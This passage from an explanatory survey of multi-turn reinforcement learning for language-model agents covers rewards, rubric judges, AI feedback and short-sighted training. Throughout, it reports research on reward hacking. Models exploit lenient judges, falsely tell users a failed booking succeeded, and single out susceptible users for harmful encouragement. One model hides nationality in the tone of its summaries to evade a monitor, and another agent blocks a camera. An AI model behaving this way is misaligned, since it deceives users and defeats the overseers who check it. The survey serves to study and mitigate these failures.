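Turn-PPO's gains over token-level PPO were small on WebShop and larger on Sokoban. GRPO's training collapsed in three of the five cases. On WebShop with long reasoning, neither dropping the division by the standard deviation, removing the KL penalty, nor using more varied tasks prevented the collapse. Li and colleagues attribute it to noisy advantage estimates and the equal credit given to every turn. Turn-PPO takes no more compute than token-level PPO, but it requires the value network that GRPO was designed to avoid, and its learning rates need careful tuning. The rewards came from the two environments, so the experiment tests credit assignment without the problem of learning human preferences.

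### What each method needs

| Method | What responds to the model | What training compares or scores | Extra requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTPO | Simulated student or customer | Pairs of complete conversations | Preference model and value network |
| CollabLLM | Simulated user | Simulated continuations of each candidate reply | Reference solutions, many extra samples |
| RLHS | Simulated user | Pairs of interactions with their outcomes | A simulation of the consequences |
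| Multi-turn DPO (Xiong and colleagues) | Code interpreter | Pairs of complete solutions | Predictable tools, new attempts each round |
| DMPO | Simulated shop or other task environment | Expert and failed trajectories | Expert examples |
| REFUEL | Simulated user | Two endings from the same point | Reward model for whole conversations |
| Turn-PPO | Shop or puzzle environment | Reward from the environment | Value network |

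Looking ahead can take a lot of computation. To score four candidate replies with three simulated futures of two turns each, the software must generate 24 further replies and 24 user messages. REFUEL needs only one extra continuation per conversation, but it has to restart the conversation from an earlier point. A simulated user can be reset exactly, whereas a real person remembers the first version of the conversation.

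Most of these methods therefore depend on a simulated user that behaves enough like a real one. *User Simulator-Guided Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Reasoning LLM-based Conversational Recommendation* (2026) tested how worse feedback affected a recommendation system. In its "blind simulator" test, recall among the top ten recommendations rose from 0.161 on the first turn to 0.194 on the second, then fell to 0.167 by the fifth, losing most of the benefit of further conversation. With noisy feedback, recall ended at 0.181, retaining more than half of the best gain.

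Developers who already have users can learn from logged conversations. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) argues that collecting pairwise preferences over long conversations is often impractical. Its method collects users' conversations with each release of a model and uses them to score new candidate replies without simulating the rest of the conversation. Developers can then improve the next release with standard single-turn training, using scores that reflect the whole conversation.

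## Can checks or written criteria replace preferences?

Automated checks can replace human preferences when a task has a definite result, and developers now train agents largely on such checks. For open-ended answers, a language model can grade replies against written criteria or compare them in place of a human. Both methods are cheap, but the models being trained can learn to satisfy written criteria with longer and less accurate answers, and AI judges have biases. Many developers therefore still train on preferences as well, mainly for style and tone.

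### Verifiable rewards

A verifiable reward comes from a program. For a maths problem, the program compares the final answer with a known solution and typically gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For code, it runs tests. Lambert describes a simple training loop that samples several answers to each question, makes the correct ones more likely, and returns to the same questions, sometimes hundreds or thousands of times. Training on example answers usually goes through the data only once or twice.

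Prolonged training against a reward model usually leads to overoptimisation, because the model's scores become unreliable on replies unlike those it was trained on. An answer check accepts a correct answer however unusual the working, so many developers can drop the KL penalty and let the policy explore further.

This protection depends on how good the check is. A maths check gives a right answer full marks even if the reasoning was faulty. When Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing two simple tests, their model learned to write faulty programs that were harder for people to catch.

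A reward of 0 or 1 also gives no credit for partial progress, and a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts score the same. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, eight attempts will all fail in 92% of cases. At a 50% success rate, all eight score the same less than 1% of the time. Many developers therefore keep only the problems that the starting model solves 20–80% of the time.

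### Why agents train on checks

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls verifiable rewards the dominant approach for building reasoning models and agents. One reason is that a check on the final result covers the whole trajectory. In the restaurant example, a program can confirm that there is a booking for four on Friday, so a question about the part of town can earn credit for leading to that booking.

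Another reason is the length of the work. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) describes Agents-A1, an agent from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory trained on trajectories that average 45,000 tokens. A person would need about two hours to read one and about four to compare two. Software can also produce tasks with known answers. For web research, the developers' software follows links from one wiki page to the next, takes the subject of the last page as the answer, and writes a question that hides the names along the way.

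A program can still check the wrong thing. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that if an agent searches an old copy of the web, its reward can favour a fact that is no longer true.

### What a travel planner lost

Training on one task's checks can also make a model worse at other tasks. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models to plan trips with six search tools, including one for flights. A plan succeeded only if it met every commonsense rule, such as not inventing a hotel, and every user constraint, such as a budget.

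The models first learned to imitate 1,198 successful trajectories with about nine tool calls each. They then trained with reinforcement learning on about 1,000 more requests, using one of four rewards. The densest reward gave partial credit for each rule a plan met. A medium reward gave credit only for meeting all the rules in a category, and the sparsest gave credit only for complete success. A staged reward moved from dense to sparse during training. The researchers also tested the models on seven sets of factual questions, with Wikipedia search as the only tool. The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter model.

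| Training | Successful travel plans | Accuracy on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 19.7% | 41.9% |
| Densest reward | 62.8% | 36.7% |
| Medium reward | 58.9% | 42.9% |
| Sparsest reward | 60.9% | 38.7% |
| Staged reward | 57.0% | 41.1% |

The densest reward gave the best travel plans but lowered accuracy on all seven question sets, by 16 points on one and by less than 6 on each of the others. Wu and colleagues attribute this to overly dense rewards, which fit the model too closely to travel planning. They call the drop an alignment tax, the term Ouyang and colleagues used for InstructGPT's drops in performance.

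The reward's density can't fully explain the loss, because the model also lost about three points with the sparsest reward. The densest reward improved the smaller models' accuracy on other questions, from 11.5% to 24.3% with 1.5 billion parameters and from 30.7% to 31.6% with 3 billion. The loss is still a good reason to test an agent outside its training task, because the travel reward didn't reveal it.

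### Marking against a rubric

Most questions have no answer that a program can look up. A *rubric* breaks the quality of a reply into criteria, and a language model judges whether the reply meets each one. If criterion $k$ has weight $w_k$, and $s_k$ is 1 when the judge passes it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Another language model usually writes a separate rubric for each prompt. Lambert gives an example for a prompt requesting five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition, with ten criteria that include naming exactly five artefacts and choosing each from a different culture and period. If only these two and clear writing counted, with weights of 5, 3 and 2, a muddled reply that met the first two would score 0.8. Only one of the ten criteria mentions accuracy, and it also includes clarity and good organisation, so a lenient judge might pass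 a tidy list of invented artefacts.

Rubrics can also cover a whole trajectory, for instance with a criterion that the agent must check the date before it books. But like any learned reward, they depend on a judge that makes mistakes.

### How policies exploit rubrics

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated the judge's mistakes from gaps in the rubric. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge or GPT-OSS-120B as a stronger one. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same replies against the same rubrics. At each checkpoint, the researchers measured what share of the training judge's newly credited criteria all three panel models rejected.

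With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. The judges made three kinds of errors in similar numbers: they passed replies that met only part of a criterion, counted claims that the reply only implied, or accepted a related topic in place of the specific point. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the stronger one, but in nearly the same proportions.

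The researchers also found a warning sign that doesn't require the panel. They had the policy write replies with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how probable the same replies were without the rubric. In the weak-judge runs, this probability levelled off or fell around when the panel's score peaked, while the training judge's score kept rising.

A stronger judge did not fix the rubrics themselves. After a model was trained with the stronger judge on medical questions, the panel of three models preferred its reply to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric. Without the rubric, the panel preferred the original model's reply on 78.4% of prompts. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

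The likely cause is the rubrics' emphasis on content to include. About 90% of their weight went to things a reply should contain, and less than 9% to checking that its claims were true or that it left out something unwanted. A writer who can list the facts a good answer needs still can't list every way it might mislead or ramble. Mahmoud and colleagues caution that this evidence is correlational, and they ran each setting only once. However, AI judges often favour long replies, so that bias is unlikely to explain why they preferred the original model's shorter ones.

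*Rubric Dropout* found an even steeper decline on science questions. The score given by a stronger judge peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and fell by about 22 points by step 600. Late in training, the replies were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science reply reached the length limit.

The paper's remedy is to leave out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that a trick that satisfies one criterion isn't always rewarded. Leaving out about half the criteria raised the final science score from about 46% to 53%, but the score still fell 16 points from its peak. One weakness is that rubrics contain overlapping criteria. If three criteria cover the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only 12.5% of the time. Removing similar criteria together improved the results further.

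Other researchers work directly on the judge or the rubric. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) plant known biases in a judge to see when a policy starts to exploit them. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in rubrics before training.

### AI feedback

A language model can also choose between two replies in place of a human rater. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic used this method in *Constitutional AI* to train an assistant to be harmless. They wrote 16 short principles, the "constitution", and applied them in two stages.

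In the first stage, a model that was already helpful answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. It then criticised and rewrote each reply four times, using a randomly chosen principle each time. The researchers trained a pretrained model to imitate the rewritten replies. In the second stage, this model wrote pairs of replies, and another model judged which was better under a random principle. If the judge gave reply A a 70% probability of being better, the preference model's training target was 70% rather than 100%. The rest of the procedure was ordinary RLHF.

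The method removed only the human labels for harmlessness. The preference model was trained on 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, and the model that wrote the criticisms had also been trained on human feedback. Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful than an equally helpful one trained entirely on human labels. It also almost never dodged sensitive questions, which the earlier assistant had often done.

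Part of this advantage came from a change in instructions. The crowdworkers in the final test were told to prefer replies that explained an objection over evasive ones. The people who labelled the older harmlessness data were asked only which reply was less harmful, and their labels probably taught the earlier assistant to be evasive. The comparison therefore doesn't show that AI labels would be better than human labels collected under the same instructions.

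With too much training, the assistant became overly harsh or added stock comfort to its replies, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Bai and colleagues reduced this partly by rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction, which took far less work than collecting new labels.

AI feedback has since become a standard part of training. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while an AI comparison costs less than a cent. Human labels are noisier, but AI labels have more systematic biases, such as higher ratings for the judge model's own writing. Like a person, an AI that compares single replies still has to guess how the conversation will continue, although having it read whole conversations costs far less than having a person read them.

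### Where developers still use human preferences

According to Lambert, preference training mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to measure, while verifiable rewards build skill in maths and code. Academic experiments often find that AI preferences work about as well as human ones, but leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. The data may give them finer control over a product's behaviour, though Lambert knows of no study that has tested this.

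Published training reports differ in how much they rely on human preferences. Nvidia has combined human preferences from the data company Scale AI with AI feedback for several of its Nemotron models. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, keeps an RLHF stage but collects no new human labels. It takes prompts from Anthropic's public preference data, ignores the recorded choices, and scores the model's new replies with an existing open reward model. None of the three training stages in the outline for Agents-A1 is devoted to human preferences. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), developers trained separate specialist models with rewards suited to each field, then trained one model to match them. This replaced the mixed reinforcement learning stage they had used before.

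Many developers disclose too little for outsiders to tell how much human judgement went into a model. Of the 26 reports on reasoning models from 2025 that Lambert lists, 16 came without open training data. Lambert also says that outsiders can't check whether finished models behave as developers intended in their instructions to labellers. For research agents, *Autonomous Research Agents* notes that developers typically release the model and its training data but not a reward that others can run. OpenAI did disclose that the GPT-4o update it withdrew in 2025 had used a reward based on users' ratings.

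### Qualities that checks and rubrics miss

Tone is one quality that is hard to capture in written criteria. A blunt reply and a kind one can give the same sound advice to a user who is panicking about a presentation. A rubric can include warmth, but a policy can easily satisfy it with a stock phrase, as the assistant that told people they were "valued" did. Judgement about what to leave out is also hard to capture, as the long medical answers showed.

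Models can also learn from human choices how to write rubrics. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trained models to write criteria that favour the research reports people preferred. These rubrics did better than general criteria written by people, but the best matched people's preferences only about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the remaining errors probably come from disagreement between people, and the rest from preferences the criteria missed.

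Some qualities depend on how a person experiences the result. A travel plan can meet the budget and every dietary rule but pack in so much that the traveller comes home exhausted. A program can't detect this unless someone has written a rule for it, and a rater comparing two plans on a screen may miss it too.

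## Does optimising over many turns create new problems?

Multi-turn training can still lead to overoptimisation, and it adds new problems. AI judges often fail to pick the better of two long trajectories. Agents rewarded for final results can come to rely on having time to fix their mistakes. They can also learn to influence the user, or to take an early step that makes a later reward easier to earn. Some researchers therefore propose short-sighted training, which rewards each step for how useful an overseer predicts it will be rather than for its actual results. The evidence that longer horizons encourage such behaviour still comes from small, artificial experiments.

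### The same rise and fall

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to write a counsellor's next reply to a patient. The reward came from a Bradley–Terry model based on clinical psychologists' judgements. As an outside check, they used MindEval, a benchmark in which the model counsels a simulated patient for ten turns and an AI judge rates the conversation from 1 to 6.

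The reward model's score kept rising over 200 training steps, but the MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and averaged 3.39 over the last quarter of training. The share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. When the researchers trained the model to write short stories with a different reward model, almost every story eventually contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. A single "Okay" is harmless, and a reward model that scores one reply at a time can't detect that most of the policy's replies start the same way.

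Multi-turn training might help, because the policy continues its own conversations and the reward model can detect the repetition in the history. To test this, Baldo and colleagues had the policy write up to four replies to a simulated patient. MindEval scores again rose and then fell while the reward model's score kept climbing. In this setting, the policy's faults included asking several questions at once and praising patients for very little.

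The reward for each conversation was the average score of its individual replies, so an early reply got credit for the scores of later ones. Adding up the scores instead can create an incentive to prolong conversations, which averaging avoids. The reward model, unlike the one in MTPO, never compared complete conversations, so the experiment doesn't test whether preferences over whole conversations are as easy to exploit.

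The researchers also tried to repair the reward model. They built about 15,000 pairs in which the preferred reply had none of the bad habits found so far and the rejected reply had at least one, and added them to the original training set of about 30,000 examples. The reward model's test accuracy barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%. A policy trained against the new model showed the same rise and fall, mostly with new bad habits, such as ending a conversation with a curt reply like "Night."

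### Penalties that change during training

The method that Baldo and colleagues propose, Dynalize, looks for bad habits while the policy is training. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent replies with their reward scores. It can add one habit to a list if the habit seems to earn reward while making replies worse. A smaller model then checks every new reply against the list, and the training reward becomes

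$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - 0.5\,k(x,y)$$

where $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score and $k$ is the number of listed habits in the reply. A reply that scores 1.4 but has two of these habits drops to 0.4, below a plain reply that scores 0.9. The software removes a habit from the list when it no longer appears in the sampled replies.

The table shows the benchmark results. Counselling scores are out of 6 and story scores out of 100.

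| | Reward model alone | With penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling, best point in training | 3.69 | 3.92 |
| Counselling, last quarter of training | 3.39 | 3.84 |
| Stories, best point in training | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| Stories, last quarter of training | 56.0 | 60.8 |

Both scores peaked higher and fell less with penalties. Counselling replies improved most in how natural they sounded. The same language model wrote the penalties and judged the results, which could have favoured the method, but two other AI judges found an advantage at least as large. Penalties also kept MindEval scores high in multi-turn training. However, Dynalize can only respond once a habit has appeared in several replies, and checking every reply takes extra computation.

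### Judging whole trajectories

Developers could train on comparisons of whole trajectories instead, but they would need a judge that can tell which one is better. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests judges on this with Plan-RewardBench, a set of 1,171 pairs of agent trajectories. Both trajectories in a pair are attempts at the same task with the same tools. The tasks involve planning, recovering from errors, refusing unsafe requests and recognising when no available tool would help. AI models supplied the labels. In a check of 291 pairs, two people usually agreed with each other about which trajectory was better.

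The best judge, Qwen-Plus, was right 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On the hardest planning tasks with several user messages, GPT-5 was right only 46% of the time. Accuracy was fairly stable for inputs of up to about 4,000 tokens but dropped sharply above 32,000, where several judges did worse than chance. The benchmark probably has few pairs that long, since trajectories averaged about 6,500 tokens even in the category where they were longest.

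Accuracy did not fall steadily with the number of turns.

| Turns | AI judges | Reward models that output a score |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 60.2% | 56.8% |
| 6–15 | 62.5% | 58.0% |
| 16–20 | 71.8% | 64.8% |
| 21–30 | 64.2% | 57.8% |
| 31 or more | 65.8% | 52.0% |

The reward models performed close to chance on the longest trajectories. The shortest ones were also hard to judge, probably because many of them tested whether the agent should use a tool at all.

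The judges' mistakes followed patterns that an agent could learn to exploit. The judges often favoured agents that made unnecessary tool calls or repeated a failed call without changing it. They also tended to reward agents for completing the original plan after the user had changed the request, and to overlook a safety violation that came after many helpful turns.

An imperfect judge can still help choose among a few attempts. When Qwen-Plus chose among four attempts on a separate test of tool use, the agent's score rose from 48.7 to 55.1, compared with 61.5 for perfect choices. Prolonged training is riskier because the policy has far more opportunity to learn behaviour that the judge wrongly rewards.

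### When turns run out

Rewards from a program that checks the final result avoid many of these errors, but training on them can have another side effect. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with these rewards on four tasks, then limited how many turns the agents could take. The table shows how often Qwen3 8B solved a task in at least one of eight attempts. The last column is for BudgetMix, a variant of the training.

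| Task | Turns allowed | Original model | GRPO | GRPO with BudgetMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 25% | 42.8% | 31.5% | 45.5% |
| Coding | 100% | 56.8% | 66.5% | 66.8% |
| Grid puzzle | 25% | 34.0% | 31.9% | 40.8% |
| Grid puzzle | 100% | 58.5% | 78.0% | 79.6% |
| Tool calls | 25% | 4.8% | 3.8% | 10.5% |
| Tool calls | 100% | 37.8% | 45.0% | 47.2% |
| Database queries | 25% | 29.8% | 27.0% | 33.1% |
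| Database queries | 100% | 40.8% | 49.4% | 50.4% |

Ordinary GRPO improved performance on all four tasks when all the turns were available. When only a quarter of the turns were available, the trained model did worse than the original model on every task, even though the prompt stated the limit.

To find out why, the researchers compared the next steps that the original and trained versions of Qwen3 4B would take in the same situations. The trained model's step was better in only 46.8% of coding situations and 42.8% of grid situations. After the researchers inserted a mistake, those figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. Training had mainly taught the model to recover from errors.

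The coding figures may understate the quality of the trained model's steps. The researchers scored each step by how many tests its code passed, so a step that tried something out to locate a bug would score poorly. The grid figures are stronger evidence, because the researchers could calculate exactly how good each move was if the agent played perfectly afterwards.

Relying on recovering from mistakes is dangerous when a mistake is permanent, such as a payment to the wrong person. BudgetMix addresses this by randomly limiting each training task to between 10% and 100% of the full number of turns. An agent that runs out of turns gets no reward. Averaged over both model sizes and three training algorithms, agents trained with BudgetMix scored 7.5 percentage points higher than ordinarily trained agents when both had a quarter of the turns, and slightly higher when both had all of them. Zhu and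 colleagues did not include agents trained on single replies, so their results don't show whether single-turn training would avoid the problem.

### Learning to steer users

An agent rewarded for a user's later feedback can get better feedback by changing what the user does. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B with repeated rounds of KTO on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). The conversations were only one or two turns long.

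In one setting, a user asks the model to book something, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Simulated users tended to give poor ratings when the model mentioned the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to question whether the user should make the trip. In another, a user is unsure whether to do something harmful, such as trying smoking. The simulation assumed that users who went ahead would have a good experience and rate the model's later replies more highly. The model learned to encourage these users and leave out the risks. The researchers acknowledge that this assumption is unrealistic, but the result shows that rewarding later satisfaction can lead a model to give bad advice.

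The model also learned to single out susceptible users from their background information, even when only 2% of simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, and it treated almost everyone else appropriately. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity largely failed to detect the change. Adding safety examples had little effect, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another AI model to filter out harmful conversations stopped the false claims about bookings, but the trained model learned to discourage users from booking instead.

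These results provide little evidence about whether longer horizons are worse. In exploratory runs of up to ten steps, Williams and colleagues found no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with runs of one or two. They attribute this to unstable training and expect better long-horizon methods to make manipulation more effective, but their experiments didn't test that prediction and involved no real users.

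### The case for short-sighted training

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, consider reward hacks that take several steps, each necessary but none sufficient alone. An agent might first weaken a test and later pass it. Ordinary reinforcement learning can discover such a plan because it credits an action $a$ in situation $s$ with the immediate reward $r(s,a)$ plus the value of the next situation. Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA) replaces that value with an overseer's forecast:

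$$r(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

The approval $r^A$ measures how useful the overseer expects the action to be for the rest of the task. It must not depend on what actually happens next. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer considers useful. Single-turn preference training already works like this if raters judge each reply by where it is likely to lead.

The Google DeepMind researchers first tried MONA on a programming task. Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a problem, then a program that had to pass them. Another model graded whether the tests were correct, but not how thoroughly they covered the problem. Passing the tests counted ten times as much as writing them.

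Suppose trivial and thorough tests both earn the full 0.1 for correctness. If the program passes all the trivial tests but only 60% of the thorough ones, the trivial set totals 1.1 and the thorough set 0.7, so ordinary reinforcement learning favours trivial tests. With MONA, both sets earn 0.1 at the first step and the later score does not affect that step, so the agent gains nothing by making the tests trivial.

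The results matched this reasoning. Both methods used the same scores, and each was run ten times. Ordinary training earned more measured reward than MONA but produced worse programs, which did badly on separate, high-quality tests.

In a second experiment, the model first summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers had made nationality a perfect predictor of the correct decision in the data, while the applicant's income and expenses predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the summary's tone, describing the same finances more critically for English applicants than for Welsh ones. When the researchers changed only the stated nationality, this model's performance fell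 sharply. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without using nationality, and the change did not affect its performance.

The monitor probably did not cause the hidden signals. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still encoded nationality in the tone. They think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training.

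Both experiments with language models had only two steps. The researchers tested a longer task in a simple grid, where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it detects a box going in. Agents trained with a long horizon learned to block the camera with one box and then push in both for extra reward, but the MONA agent did not.

MONA doesn't prevent hacks that need only one step, such as flattering the user or writing a program that returns the expected test answers. It also removes only the incentive that reinforcement learning creates, so a model could still pursue longer plans for other reasons. And it can rule out excellent plans that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues cite AlphaGo's move against Lee Sedol that baffled top Go players and later proved brilliant. They intend MONA for future agents whose plans people can't reliably evaluate,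 and don't recommend it for today's systems, where they think developers can still detect and fix most reward hacking.

### Forecasts or outcomes?

Those who favour judging outcomes reply that the overseer's forecast is easy to distort. An overseer who thinks a confident guess will work out better than a question will approve the guess, and short-sighted training never corrects that mistake. A persuasive agent can also make its advice look better than it is. Liang and colleagues found that simulated shoppers' immediate ratings rose while the advice got worse, and found the same pattern in restaurant recommendations and course advice. Showing evaluators simulated outcomes improved the advice in all three settings. Models trained this way on shopping alone also did better on general tests of truthfulness and hallucination, while those trained on immediate ratings did worse than before training.

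Farquhar and colleagues respond that misleading a user in one reply is a single-step hack, which developers should tackle with better oversight. They argue that judging outcomes allows multi-step hacks to return. In the loan task, they based approval for each summary on the decision that a fixed copy of the model then made from it. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone, even though its training was still short-sighted.

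The outcome measure was sound in only one of the two experiments. For shoppers, it recorded whether the product met their needs, so seeing the outcome exposed bad advice. In the loan task, it rewarded using nationality, which the researchers wanted to prevent. Judging outcomes therefore makes most sense when developers can measure success well, and relying on forecasts when they trust an overseer's judgement more than the measure.

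Developers can also choose a horizon in between, counting actual rewards for a few steps and using the overseer's forecast after that. In the grid task, when the forecasts were noisy, fully short-sighted agents often failed to push a box into the hole. A somewhat longer horizon let them do the task properly, but an even longer one led them to block the camera.
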